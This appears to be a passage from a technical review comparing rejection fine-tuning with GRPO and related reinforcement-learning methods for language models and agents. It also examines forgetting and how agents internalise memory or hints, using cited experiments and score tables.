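GRPO gives hard tasks more weight than plain rejection fine-tuning does, but less than training on an equal number of samples from each task would. But a task with a 2% success rate produces no successes in 85% of groups of eight attempts, and those groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

### Both methods with fresh samples

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current model generated four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. The paper's form of rejection fine-tuning, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), trains on the correct solutions and then samples again. RAFT++ adds the weight w and clipping. Reinforce, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, uses rewards of +1 and −1. The figures are average accuracies on three mathematics tests,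 with 16 attempts per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce without uniform groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain RAFT was 4.0 points behind GRPO on the Qwen model and 2.5 behind on the LLaMA model. RAFT++, which corrects for old samples, narrowed those gaps by 3.8 and 1.7 points, although it still never trained on a failure. Clipping was essential, since the method did worse than plain RAFT when it used the weight w without clipping.

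Reinforce uses failures and still did worse than RAFT++, so failures don't help automatically. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the training data on the LLaMA model. The largest improvement came from dropping problems on which all four solutions were wrong. On such a problem, Reinforce makes every solution the model tried less likely, with no correct solution to make more likely. Dropping the problems with four correct solutions made little difference, and so did dividing by the standard deviation. With both kinds of problem removed, Reinforce matches GRPO, as the last row of the table shows. Most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce therefore comes from ignoring problems whose solutions are all correct or all wrong.

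This can't explain why GRPO beats RAFT++, since rejection fine-tuning has no accepted samples for those problems and so doesn't train on them either. Xiong and colleagues point instead to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, but its entropy fell quickly, its progress then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. A model with low entropy keeps producing nearly the same solutions, so it finds few new ones to learn from. To test this explanation, they raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which allows unlikely tokens to gain more probability. Entropy stayed higher, and RAFT++ performed better later in training.

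### Successes only and failures only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two parts of reinforcement learning separately. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only to make its correct solutions more probable and another only to make its incorrect solutions less probable. During training, both copies generated eight new solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

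| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained only on failures never received a correct solution to imitate, yet on MATH it scored within a point of GRPO with one attempt and could still solve the full range of problems the base model could. Training only on successes improved one-attempt accuracy almost as much but lost 5.7 points at 256 attempts. The AIME results point the same way, but that test has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

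The update to individual tokens explains the difference. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, samples the first, and reaches a wrong answer. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, the update changes the scores behind these probabilities in proportion to −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, so the alternative that the model already preferred gains more. If the answer were right, the signs would be reversed, and the update would lower the scores of both alternatives even if one of them also led to a correct solution. Over many updates, training on successes concentrates probability on the solutions that happened to come up first. Training on failures stops updating the model on a problem once the model no longer fails on it.

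A narrow range of outputs is a particular problem when rejection fine-tuning is repeated over several rounds, because each round depends on varied solutions from the previous round's model.

Learning from failures alone can work only if the model already gives good alternatives a reasonable probability. Zhu and colleagues' second experiment shows how much ability their models already had. They trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning, in its non-reasoning mode. Training on failures alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached in reasoning mode without this training, while training on successes alone brought no improvement. Both of their models belong to the Qwen family, which is strong at mathematics, and a weaker model would have fewer good alternatives to draw on.

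Near misses also teach a model much more than random wrong answers, according to a 2025 result by Hamdan and Yuret. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites this result and trains a separate model to produce such near misses, in the form of plausible but incorrect reasoning. This doesn't conflict with the previous section's finding that models can improve by imitating incorrect solutions. Those solutions served as examples of orderly reasoning, and the model became more likely to write such text.

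### Samples drawn only once

Xiong and colleagues' RAFT drew new samples in every iteration. Many developers instead sample once from the starting model and fine-tune on the result. *Is it RL or Data?* compared this simpler procedure with GRPO on a counting task, in which the model applies several filters and transformations to a range of whole numbers and reports a single number. Both methods trained an adapter on Qwen3-4B-Base, with three runs per condition. The central comparison and success criterion were fixed before training began.

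The experiment used three sets of training problems: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 from the mixed set that the base model solved in some but not all of eight attempts. On the first two sets, each method drew 19,200 samples. Rejection fine-tuning drew them all at the start, 192 per problem, while GRPO drew 64 from the current model at each of 300 steps. Rejection fine-tuning was run with nine combinations of settings on each problem set, and GRPO with only one, to make the comparison fair to rejection fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, where the base model scored 67.3%.

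| Training problems | Rejection fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

One round of rejection fine-tuning barely changed accuracy when the model gave its most likely answer, but raised it from 42.5% to between 51% and 54% when the model answered with some randomness. A control run that rewarded any properly formatted answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3% by the same measure, so rejection fine-tuning may have taught the model little more than the format.

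GRPO gained mostly on hard problems. The base model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the models from rejection fine-tuning between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%. Rejection fine-tuning did worse on them partly because it kept every correct sample, so it followed ∇p(x) rather than ∇log p(x), and only 595 of the 7,961 accepted samples from the mixed set came from hard problems. Keeping an equal number of samples per problem might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment did not include this.

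A test added after the first results ran three rounds of rejection fine-tuning on the 73 problems, sampling from the latest model each round. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO. That gain is not much larger than the 2.3 points by which the same model's scores could differ between machines. The other 7.7 points could come from learning from failures, from drawing new samples 300 times rather than three, or from GRPO's higher learning rate and somewhat larger number of samples on this problem set.

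The experiment rules out the popular explanation that GRPO won merely because it ignores problems that are too easy or too hard. If that were the reason, rejection fine-tuning on the 73 informative problems should have closed most of the gap, but it scored 2.7 points lower than rejection fine-tuning on the full mixed set.

These results are compatible with Xiong and colleagues'. Rejection fine-tuning comes close to GRPO when it samples from the current model in every iteration and has a large supply of problems, but it fell far behind when it sampled once from the starting model with 100 problems. The second result comes from a single artificial task and a small model, so the figure of 8 to 11 points may not carry over to other tasks, but it's the better guide to what a developer loses by sampling only once.

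Neither method taught the model to solve problems it could not already solve. In the counting experiment, with 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% of the first 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96% to 97%. GRPO made the model reliably solve problems it had solved only occasionally, as self-training did in the chemistry experiment in the first section.

### Software agents trained in two stages

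Developers often train agents with rejection fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to fix bugs in real Python projects. The agent receives a bug report, explores the code with shell commands, edits files and submits a patch, which passes if the project's tests succeed.

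The untrained model often failed before it got to the bug. It would reason correctly about the next step but write the command in a form that the program running the agent could not read, or put several commands into one turn when the rules allowed only one. Golubev and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests, about 9% of the attempts. They fine-tuned the model on these for one pass, excluding every turn that had caused a formatting error from the loss.

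Reinforcement learning followed, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups without a learning signal and gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability. Each group consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The first stage allowed the agent up to 40 turns per attempt. The second allowed up to 80, doubled the context length, and dropped tasks the agent had never solved or already solved most of the time. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of such repairs, and on two monthly collections of newer tasks.

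| Model | SWE-bench Verified, 1 attempt | SWE-bench Verified, 10 attempts | May tasks | June tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.4 | 31.0 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| After rejection fine-tuning | 20.5 | 43.0 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| After reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 35.7 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 31.2 |
| After reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 39.0 | 58.4 | 35.0 | 31.7 |

Rejection fine-tuning added 9.1 points and reinforcement learning another 18.5. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because reinforcement learning had far more data. It ran for more than 100 iterations of 1,000 to 3,000 trajectories each, whereas rejection fine-tuning made 50 updates on a single set. Further rounds of rejection fine-tuning would have been the natural comparison, but the study didn't run any. Starting with rejection fine-tuning does make sense, because an agent that can't issue a valid command fails at nearly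 everything, and reinforcement learning can't learn from groups in which every attempt fails.

Two problems during training illustrate the earlier points about failures and old samples. Some developers discard trajectories that exceed the length limit. Golubev and colleagues warn against this because the agent was often repeating itself in a loop in these trajectories. Without them, the agent gets no penalty for looping and may do it more. Midway through training, an update to the sampling software also caused it to exclude unlikely tokens. Scores rose at first, declined within 5 to 10 iterations, and recovered once the full range of tokens was restored. The algorithm had been computing w against a distribution that no longer matched the samples.

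When the developers collected the first trajectories, they also included in the prompt a worked example of an agent fixing a faulty prime-number script. They deleted the example before fine-tuning, and the trained models never saw it. In this sense, the trained agent keeps its gains when the example is removed. How much the example contributed to those gains is unknown, because the study reports only one score for the untrained model, not separate scores with and without the example.

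*CUA-Master* (2026) uses the same order for agents that operate a computer. It repeats rejection fine-tuning over several rounds, each time starting from the same base model with a larger set of accepted trajectories, and switches to reinforcement learning when progress levels off. *OneReason Technical Report* reverses the order. Its developers found that reinforcement learning with GRPO made poor use of correct but rare trajectories and tended to lose useful behaviours between updates, so after GRPO training they collected such trajectories and fine-tuned on them.

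### Generalisation and forgetting

A gain on the training task matters less if it disappears when the task changes slightly, or if the model loses other skills. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) tested for the first problem by changing the rules or images in a card game and a visual navigation task after training. Models trained by reinforcement learning handled the changes, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning had largely memorised the training rules. The models still needed supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to produce a stable output format, as the software agent did.

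The data may explain part of this difference. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning benefits from concentrating on examples of medium difficulty. In its image-task experiments, supervised fine-tuning on examples filtered by difficulty could do better than GRPO on unfamiliar data. This explanation may not extend to models that learn from their own reasoning, because the study trained on correct labels supplied with the data, and the same kind of selection did not help rejection fine-tuning in the counting experiment.

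*RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) links the loss of old skills to how far the trained model has moved from the original, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. By this account, a model forgets less under reinforcement learning because it learns from its own outputs and settles on a solution close to where it started.

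Rejection fine-tuning on a model's own samples should share this advantage. Of all distributions that contain only passing outputs, including a teacher's correct answers, the filtered distribution q is the closest to the original model. Its KL divergence from that model is −log p(x), or 1.61 for a task with a 20% success rate. But in practice the model is trained on a limited number of samples from q, often several times over, and can end up far from both q and the original model. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, RAFT++ moved away from the starting model faster than GRPO in early training.

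*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that forgetting depends heavily on the age of the samples. Fine-tuning on outputs sampled once from the initial model caused severe forgetting. Models forgot less when new samples were drawn at the start of each pass through the data, or when they were fine-tuned on outputs saved from a reinforcement learning run, but reinforcement learning itself still caused the least forgetting overall. The simple Reinforce algorithm could preserve old skills as well as GRPO did, so GRPO's way of computing advantages can't be what protects them. The practical lesson for rejection fine-tuning is to sample again as training proceeds, which also recovered some of the lost accuracy in the counting experiment.

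Distance from the original model does not fully explain why some models lose more of their other abilities than others. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a small study, compared three trained models whose outputs had moved almost equally far from the original's, using a different measure of distance. One kept 83% of its other abilities after supervised fine-tuning on unsuitable data, and another kept 95% after learning from a teacher's corrections to its own outputs. The third, trained by reinforcement learning, lost almost nothing, but it also learned little, improving from 44.8% to 47.2% on GSM8K.

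*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens where the model strongly predicts one continuation but the training text has another. Leaving these tokens out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks. They are common in text from other sources but rare in a model's own samples, because a model seldom produces a token to which it assigns a very low probability. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a very simple classifier, that even correct examples can cause forgetting if they also teach a particular style. Both results favour training on a model's own samples over a teacher's. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) applies this idea by converting outside examples into text closer to what the model would write, without changing the fine-tuning loss.

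Training on a model's own samples protects less against forgetting when the model wrote them with notes that are later removed from the prompt. The data are then off-policy from the first update. A step that followed obviously from the notes may be very unlikely without them, and the model may be confident of a different one. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* associates such tokens with forgetting, but the model also has to learn what the notes contained from these tokens. A developer who leaves them out of the loss to protect old skills may therefore prevent the model from learning that content.

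## Training with the memory still in the prompt: PsychAgent and AdaMEM

A developer who collects successes with a memory in the prompt can leave that memory in the training examples. PsychAgent, an April 2026 paper on a counselling agent, does this but describes the result as "internalization", the movement of skills from an external store into the weights. AdaMEM, a June 2026 paper on an agent for household and shopping tasks, uses similar training examples only to help the agent make better use of its memory. Fine-tuning improved both agents, but neither paper measures how much of the benefit remains without the memory and any other help in the prompt.

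### How PsychAgent learns from its best sessions

In *PsychAgent*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a counsellor that talks to simulated clients over a series of sessions. They first used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-32B to keep a memory, plan sessions and choose techniques. The memory consists of a client profile, which the model revises after each session, and a growing list of session summaries. Before each session, the model reads both and writes a plan.

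The techniques come from a skill tree with four levels: the school of therapy, the stage of treatment, general skills such as building empathy, and specific moves such as Socratic questioning. During a session, the model picks specific skills to use as instructions for its replies. Afterwards, it extracts new skills from the session and adds them to the tree or merges them with existing ones. In one case, it turned the general skill of agreeing a behavioural contract into a precise rule for a client who struggled to write. If tension reached 7 out of 10, the client would bring it down to 3 and then write for ten minutes.

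Next, in rejection fine-tuning, the agent holds each session eight times, trying different skills, and a judging model scores each complete attempt. Only the best attempt enters the memory for the next session. The model then trains on the chain of best attempts. For each school of therapy, Yang and colleagues used 120 client profiles for training and 20 for testing.

This filter keeps the best of every eight sessions, even if all eight are poor. Let F be the share of the model's own sessions that the judge would score below a given one. The filter multiplies that session's probability by 8F⁷, which is 1/16 for a median session, 3.8 for one at the 90th percentile and 8 for the very best. Unlike a pass/fail check, it strongly favours the highest-scoring sessions, including any that score high because of quirks in the judge.

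The training loss is

−Σₜ log π(Sₜ* | H*ₜ₋₁),

where Sₜ* is the selected session at step t and H*ₜ₋₁ is the history of the earlier selected sessions. The history is part of the input, so training makes a good fifth session more probable when the model has the record of the first four. It can't remove the need for facts about a client, because no amount of earlier training can tell the model what a new client said last week. Only the general skills could move into the weights, so the most informative removal test would take away the skill tree and leave the client's record in place.

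The formula does not list the skill tree among the inputs. In this stage's data, 20,865 of 20,869 counsellor turns carry a skill label. If the model learns to write these labels, it practises choosing skills itself and might later manage without the tree. If the labels are part of the input, it only practises following them. Yang and colleagues expect fine-tuning to reduce the model's "dependence on heavy external retrieval", but they do not measure that dependence before or after training.

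### What PsychAgent's scores can show

Yang and colleagues removed one component at a time and scored the counsellor's conduct and the client's progress. The shared scores use the same measures for every school of therapy, and the specific scores use measures designed for each school.

| Version | Counsellor, shared | Counsellor, specific | Client, shared | Client, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
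| Full system | 7.32 | 7.91 | 5.92 | 8.24 |
| No memory or planning | 7.07 | 7.66 | 5.86 | 8.03 |
| No skill tree | 7.02 | 7.52 | 5.61 | 7.90 |
| No rejection fine-tuning | 7.05 | 7.67 | 5.67 | 7.89 |

Without rejection fine-tuning, the shared counsellor score falls from 7.32 to 7.05, and the other three scores fall by similar amounts, which suggests that the stage helps. But both versions have the memory and skills available, so the comparison covers only the "notes present" column of the test design in the first section. The model could have gained the 0.27 points by absorbing the skills or just by getting better at following them.

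The second and third rows remove help, but Yang and colleagues do not specify whether they removed it only at test time or from training as well. If they removed it only at test time, the fine-tuned model still does worse without its memory or its skills. If they also removed it from training, the rows show what each component adds to the whole pipeline. Either way, calculating how much of the gain remains would require the model's score without the help before rejection fine-tuning, which the paper does not report. The appendices do not include a test with both memory and skills removed.

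The case studies show that certain combinations of skills became more common. In one, the agent agrees on a goal with the client and immediately sets a record-keeping exercise to track it. This combination appears 58 times in the 154,966 turns of the earlier training data and 30 times in the 20,869 turns from the internalization stage, where it is about four times as frequent. This suggests that the agent's habits changed, but nearly all of these turns carry skill labels, so they can't show what the agent would do without them.

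The training judge's scoring follows PsychEval, the benchmark that supplies the evaluation measures, so rejection fine-tuning selects sessions for much the same qualities that the test measures. Some of the 0.27-point difference may come from learning what scores well. The difference is also small for a comparison without margins of error. A version of PsychAgent built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 7.35 on the same measure, slightly above the 32-billion-parameter version.

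Human raters also scored PsychAgent above two other systems, so its lead over them does not come only from automatic scoring. Two graduate students with psychology-related training rated 522 dialogues from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 4.30 and 4.37 for PsychAgent, 3.94 and 4.02 for Qwen3-Max, a general-purpose model, and 3.74 and 3.65 for TheraMind, another agent designed for counselling over several sessions. However, the students did not rate a version without rejection fine-tuning, and most of the lead may come from the earlier stages. On the shared counsellor score, PsychAgent already scored 7.05 without rejection fine-tuning, compared with 5.88 for Qwen3-Max.

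### AdaMEM trains the agent to use its memory

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdaMEM*, assume that the memory will be available whenever the agent works, so they have good reason to keep it in the training examples. Their store holds successful earlier attempts, 1,596 of them for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and 7,150 for WebShop, a simulated online shop. Many agents retrieve such material once, at the start of a task. AdaMEM can do so at any step:

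1. The agent proposes an action and decides whether to consult the store.
2. If it does, the system retrieves the stored situation most like the current one, together with the rest of that successful attempt.
3. The agent writes a strategy of one to three points for its current situation.
4. It chooses an action again, this time with the strategy in its prompt.

Fine-tuning trains the third of these steps. The loss is −log π(z | s, E), where z is the strategy, s the current situation and E the retrieved experience. A strategy enters the training set only if the attempt succeeded and the agent changed its action after writing the strategy. The second condition excludes strategies that had no benefit. The benefit is Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′), where Q is the chance of eventual success after an action, a is the action taken with the strategy and a′ is the action proposed without it. This difference is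 zero when the two actions are the same.

That argument assumes the agent always takes its most probable action. In the experiments it sampled actions with some randomness, so some actions probably changed by chance. A changed action also isn't necessarily better than the original. The filter still helped on WebShop. Fine-tuning on strategies from successful attempts without this second check lowered the score from 76.1 to 73.9, while fine-tuning on the same number of strategies that passed both checks raised it to 77.4.

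| Agent | ALFWorld, % solved | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| Memory, no fine-tuning | 54.5 | 76.1 |
| Memory and fine-tuning | 59.8 | 77.4 |

An appendix lists the fine-tuned agent's ALFWorld score as 65.5%. This may be a copying error, since an agent that was not fine-tuned but had to consult its memory at every step also scored 65.5%. If the fine-tuned agent's correct score is 59.8%, consulting the memory more often helped more than fine-tuning did.

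The second filter keeps the steps at which the agent would have acted differently without a strategy, so it selects for reliance on the memory. Training then teaches the agent to write such strategies from retrieved experience, not to reach the better action unaided. After fine-tuning, the share of steps at which the agent consulted its memory rose from 34% to 36% on ALFWorld and from 63% to 74% on WebShop.

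Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned agent without memory. If training taught it only to write better strategies, its success rate on ALFWorld should fall back to about 45% without memory. It could do worse if it kept writing strategies with nothing to base them on. The agent without fine-tuning solved only 34.8% of the tasks when it had to write strategies this way. In one attempt, it failed to move a knife to a side table because it was not yet at the table. It then wrote a strategy telling itself to use "put" instead, a command that does not exist in ALFWorld.

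### When training with notes in view changes behaviour without them

Training with the memory in the prompt can still help a model that later works without it, because the same weights process both prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a condition under which this happens in *RetroAgent*. Their agent is trained with reinforcement learning, writes a lesson after each attempt and retrieves lessons for later attempts.

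Suppose the agent makes an attempt y at task x with lessons c in its prompt. Let g_c = ∇log π(y|x,c) be the gradient with the lessons in view, and g₀ = ∇log π(y|x) the gradient without them. A training step on this attempt moves the weights by ηA g_c, where η is the learning rate and A the advantage. The log-probability of the same attempt without the lessons then changes by

ηA ⟨g₀, g_c⟩ + terms of order η².

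When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product ⟨g₀, g_c⟩ is positive, and training with the lessons also makes the attempt more probable without them.

The derivation assumes a plain gradient step on a single attempt, a positive advantage, and a learning rate small enough to ignore the η² terms. Rejection fine-tuning gives every accepted output the same positive weight, so the advantage assumption holds, but the gradients may not align and the step may be too large. The condition concerns the probability of one particular attempt, which can rise a great deal and still be negligible. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove what follows if the gradients align, but do not measure the alignment.

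Alignment alone doesn't guarantee much transfer. Training on a token raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Suppose the notes contain a fact, and the model gives the token that expresses it a probability of 0.99 with the notes and 0.05 without them. The increase is then proportional to 0.01 with the notes in view and 0.95 with them hidden. Even if the change carried over perfectly to the prompt without notes, training with the notes in view would strengthen the token only about one ninety-fifth as much as training with them hidden. For a general habit that the notes make only somewhat more likely, say 0.6 instead of 0.4, it would be two thirds as much. Training with the notes in view should therefore transfer habits much better than facts. A later section covers training with the notes hidden.

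RetroAgent also tests its agent on WebShop with the retrieved lessons removed. The success rate fell from 78.9% to 76.8% in one version and from 82.3% to 77.1% in another, compared with 66.9% for ordinary GRPO. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights had largely absorbed the feedback from earlier attempts. But half of the training attempts also had no lessons in the prompt, so the agent had practised under the test's conditions, which PsychAgent had not.

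The lessons may also have contributed little to the score without memory. Apart from the lessons, RetroAgent differs from ordinary GRPO in rewarding partial progress and giving less weight to rewards from later steps. GRPO with these two changes and no lessons reached 79.7%, higher than both versions of RetroAgent in the removal test. This run serves as a practice control, and the comparison with it gives no clear sign that the lessons themselves had moved into the weights.

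### Dependence on the tools used in training

A model can also come to depend on help outside its prompt. May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, studied agents that work by writing Python code. The runtime, which executes the code, either kept variables from one turn to the next or cleared them after every turn. Variables that persist work as a memory, since an agent can store a table in one turn and use it in the next.

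May and colleagues had a teacher model solve the same 1,000 tasks in each runtime and kept only the tasks where both trajectories passed their filters. They trained one Qwen3-8B adapter on each runtime's trajectories and tested each adapter in both runtimes. In the main task, the agent inspects items to discover their hidden properties, then chooses a valuable selection within a weight limit. The table gives the selection's value as a fraction of the best possible, with a limit of 80 or 25 tool calls per turn.

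| Runtime in training | Persistent, 80 calls | Resetting, 80 calls | Persistent, 25 calls | Resetting, 25 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Resetting | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

With 80 calls per turn, the agent trained with persistent variables lost a fifth of its score in the resetting runtime and used 4.4 times as many tokens because it kept rebuilding its table. With 25 calls, it could not finish inspecting the items in one turn. Each reset erased the unfinished table, so the agent started over and hit the limit again. It averaged 681 inspections per task but reached only about 26 different items. The teacher had also worked with 25 calls per turn, so the limit was not new to the agent. May and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral and Llama models, and the gap between the runtimes again widened under the tighter limit.

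The agent trained in the runtime that reset its variables did worse when the variables persisted, although persistence could only have made the task easier. This resembles the earlier finding that putting a context back in the prompt can lower accuracy. The cause is less certain here because the instructions and worked examples in the prompt changed with the runtime. Trajectories from the resetting runtime were also about 2.3 times as long, so the two training sets differed in more than their use of variables.

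In a further test, May and colleagues kept the variables whenever the call limit interrupted a turn, but still described the runtime in the prompt as one that resets. This recovered only 17% of the lost quality. When they also told the agent which variables had been kept, it restarted its inspection much less often, but its final selections were no better.

Two of their other tasks showed no such collapse under the tighter limit, mainly because the agents wrote shorter blocks of code that the limit rarely interrupted. With 80 calls per turn, the missing variables mainly increased the number of tokens used, so a removal test that records only scores under generous limits can miss a dependence.

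## Training with the hints hidden: Memento No More

In *Memento No More* (2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026), Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues removed the hints from the training examples and then evaluated the agent without them, a test that PsychAgent and AdaMEM lack. After three rounds of training, their Llama-3.1-70B agent solved 97.9% of the test tasks on one benchmark without hints, slightly more than the 96.9% the untrained model solved with the right hints in its prompt. Their main method trains the agent to match the probabilities of a model given the hints, and doesn't filter for success. They also tried a version of rejection fine-tuning, in which they kept only the successful attempts and removed the hints before training on them.

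Memento No More describes one agent meant to handle many kinds of task. A developer who doesn't know which kind will come next has to put the hints for all of them in the prompt. With that prompt, the untrained model solved only 88.4% of the tasks.

### Round 1: matching a hinted copy of the model

At each step, the agent writes brief reasoning and Python code that can call tools, then reads the code's output. Alakuijala and colleagues trained separate agents for two benchmarks. ToolQA contains questions about six collections of data, including a citation network and flight records. OfficeBench contains tasks that involve email, calendars, documents and spreadsheets.

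The initial hints describe the tools and give "best practices", such as worked examples and step-by-step strategies. The researchers wrote them by watching the agent fail on training tasks and adding advice. They then recorded the agent solving the training tasks with the relevant hints in its prompt.

The student starts as the same model. It sees the task and the recorded steps so far, but usually not the hints. For each token of the agent's reasoning and code, the loss is

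Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / S(v)],

summed over every possible next token v, where P is the teacher's probability with the hints and S is the student's without them. This is the KL divergence between the two, and training lowers it by adjusting an adapter.

If the teacher had no hints either, P and S would be identical and the loss would be zero from the start. The training signal therefore comes entirely from the difference the hints make. Practice alone can't improve the student under this loss, so the practice control from the first section is unnecessary.

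Alakuijala and colleagues hid most of the hints from the student, dropping each section of them from its prompt independently with a probability of 0.9. They kept some because they worried that a student that never saw hints might stop attending to its prompt. If a prompt had five sections of hints, the student would see at least one in 41% of cases (1 − 0.9⁵). This hint dropout might also reduce the harm that Wang, Chen and colleagues found when they put a distilled context back in the prompt, but the main results can't confirm this because they give the trained agent's scores only without hints.

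### Later rounds: corrective hints at single steps

To train the student on its own mistakes, Alakuijala and colleagues began the second and third rounds by running the latest agent on the training tasks without hints and looking for recurring errors. They described each type of error to a language model, which searched the trajectories for the steps where that error occurred.

One ToolQA question asks which institutions took part in a study called "2D-FRFT ENCRYPTION". The agent correctly looked up the paper in the citation network, then submitted a list of every author's institution, so a university with two authors on the paper would appear twice. The researchers inserted a hint just before the faulty step: "Remember to remove duplicate institutions." With the hint, the agent reasoned that it should store the institutions in a Python set, which cannot hold duplicates, and wrote code to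 do so. The student then learned to match the hinted model's probabilities for this reasoning and code without seeing the hint.

The researchers used the same hint for every step with the same type of error, so they needed fewer than 40 corrective hints for each benchmark. The search found 99 faulty steps on ToolQA and 66 on OfficeBench in the second round, then 68 on ToolQA and 30 on OfficeBench in the third. To get more training data from so few steps, they sampled several corrected actions at each one.

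The approach resembles DAgger, a 2011 algorithm for learning from an expert. In DAgger, the learner acts and the expert supplies the right action in the situations the learner reaches. In Memento No More, the expert is the same agent with a hint, so the situations are on-policy but the corrected actions come from the hinted copy.

Some errors were hard to remove. For example, failing to print values before using them was still a common error before the third round, even though the second round had addressed it.

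### Scores without the hints

The figures are percentages of test tasks solved. They are averages over three trials, except for GPT-4o, which had one.

| Agent | Hints in the prompt | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | Tool descriptions for this task | 66.1 | 17.2 |
| Untrained Llama | All hints for this task | 96.9 | 89.1 |
| Untrained Llama | Hints for all tasks combined | 88.4 | 81.3 |
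| GPT-4o | Hints for all tasks combined | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| Trained, round 1 | None | 91.8 | 82.8 |
| Trained, round 2 | None | 95.7 | 87.3 |
| Trained, round 3 | None | 97.9 | 90.3 |

Calculating the retained share requires the untrained model's score with no hints, which the table doesn't include. That score must lie between zero and the score with tool descriptions only, since a model can hardly do better without knowing what its tools are called. The retained share after round 1 is therefore between 83% and 95% on ToolQA and between 91% and 93% on OfficeBench. The scores after round 3 can't be used to calculate the retained share for the initial hints, because by then the agent had also learned from the corrective hints.

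Much of what the agent retained was factual. It had to know the names and arguments of nine tools on ToolQA and 20 on OfficeBench, and a tool's details didn't appear in its prompt until it had used that tool. But these facts recur throughout the training trajectories, so the result may not extend to a note that matters in only one or two tasks.

The corrective hints removed about three quarters of the errors that remained on ToolQA after round 1 and somewhat under half of those on OfficeBench. The trained agent's leads over the other agents on OfficeBench are less certain. After round 1, it was only 1.5 points ahead of the untrained agent with combined hints, and each agent's average score has a standard error of about 3 points. Its final lead over GPT-4o is less than half a task on a test of about 90 tasks.

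ToolQA generates its 1,076 tasks from 100 question templates, and every template appeared in both training and test tasks. Alakuijala and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with some templates kept out of training. On these unseen templates, the agent solved 79.7% of the tasks after the first round, 85.8% after the second and 86.4% after the third, compared with 74.7% for untrained Llama with combined hints and 87.1% for GPT-4o. The trained agent's final score was 11.5 points lower than in the main experiment, but the untrained model's score was 13.7 points lower, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the trained agent had memorised solutions. The third round added little, which suggests that its hints were more specific to the questions that had prompted them.

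The trained models showed no loss of ability on the Python programming test HumanEval or on GSM8K. Both tests are narrow, and the agent had written Python throughout its training.

A developer could also try to avoid the long prompt without training, by having the agent identify the kind of task and load only the relevant hints. Alakuijala and colleagues did not test such an agent. If it always chose correctly, it would score 96.9% and 89.1%, about a point below the trained agent on each benchmark. The clearer advantage of training is that the trained agents read only 7% to 10% as many input tokens as the other agents and ran three to four times as fast as untrained Llama.

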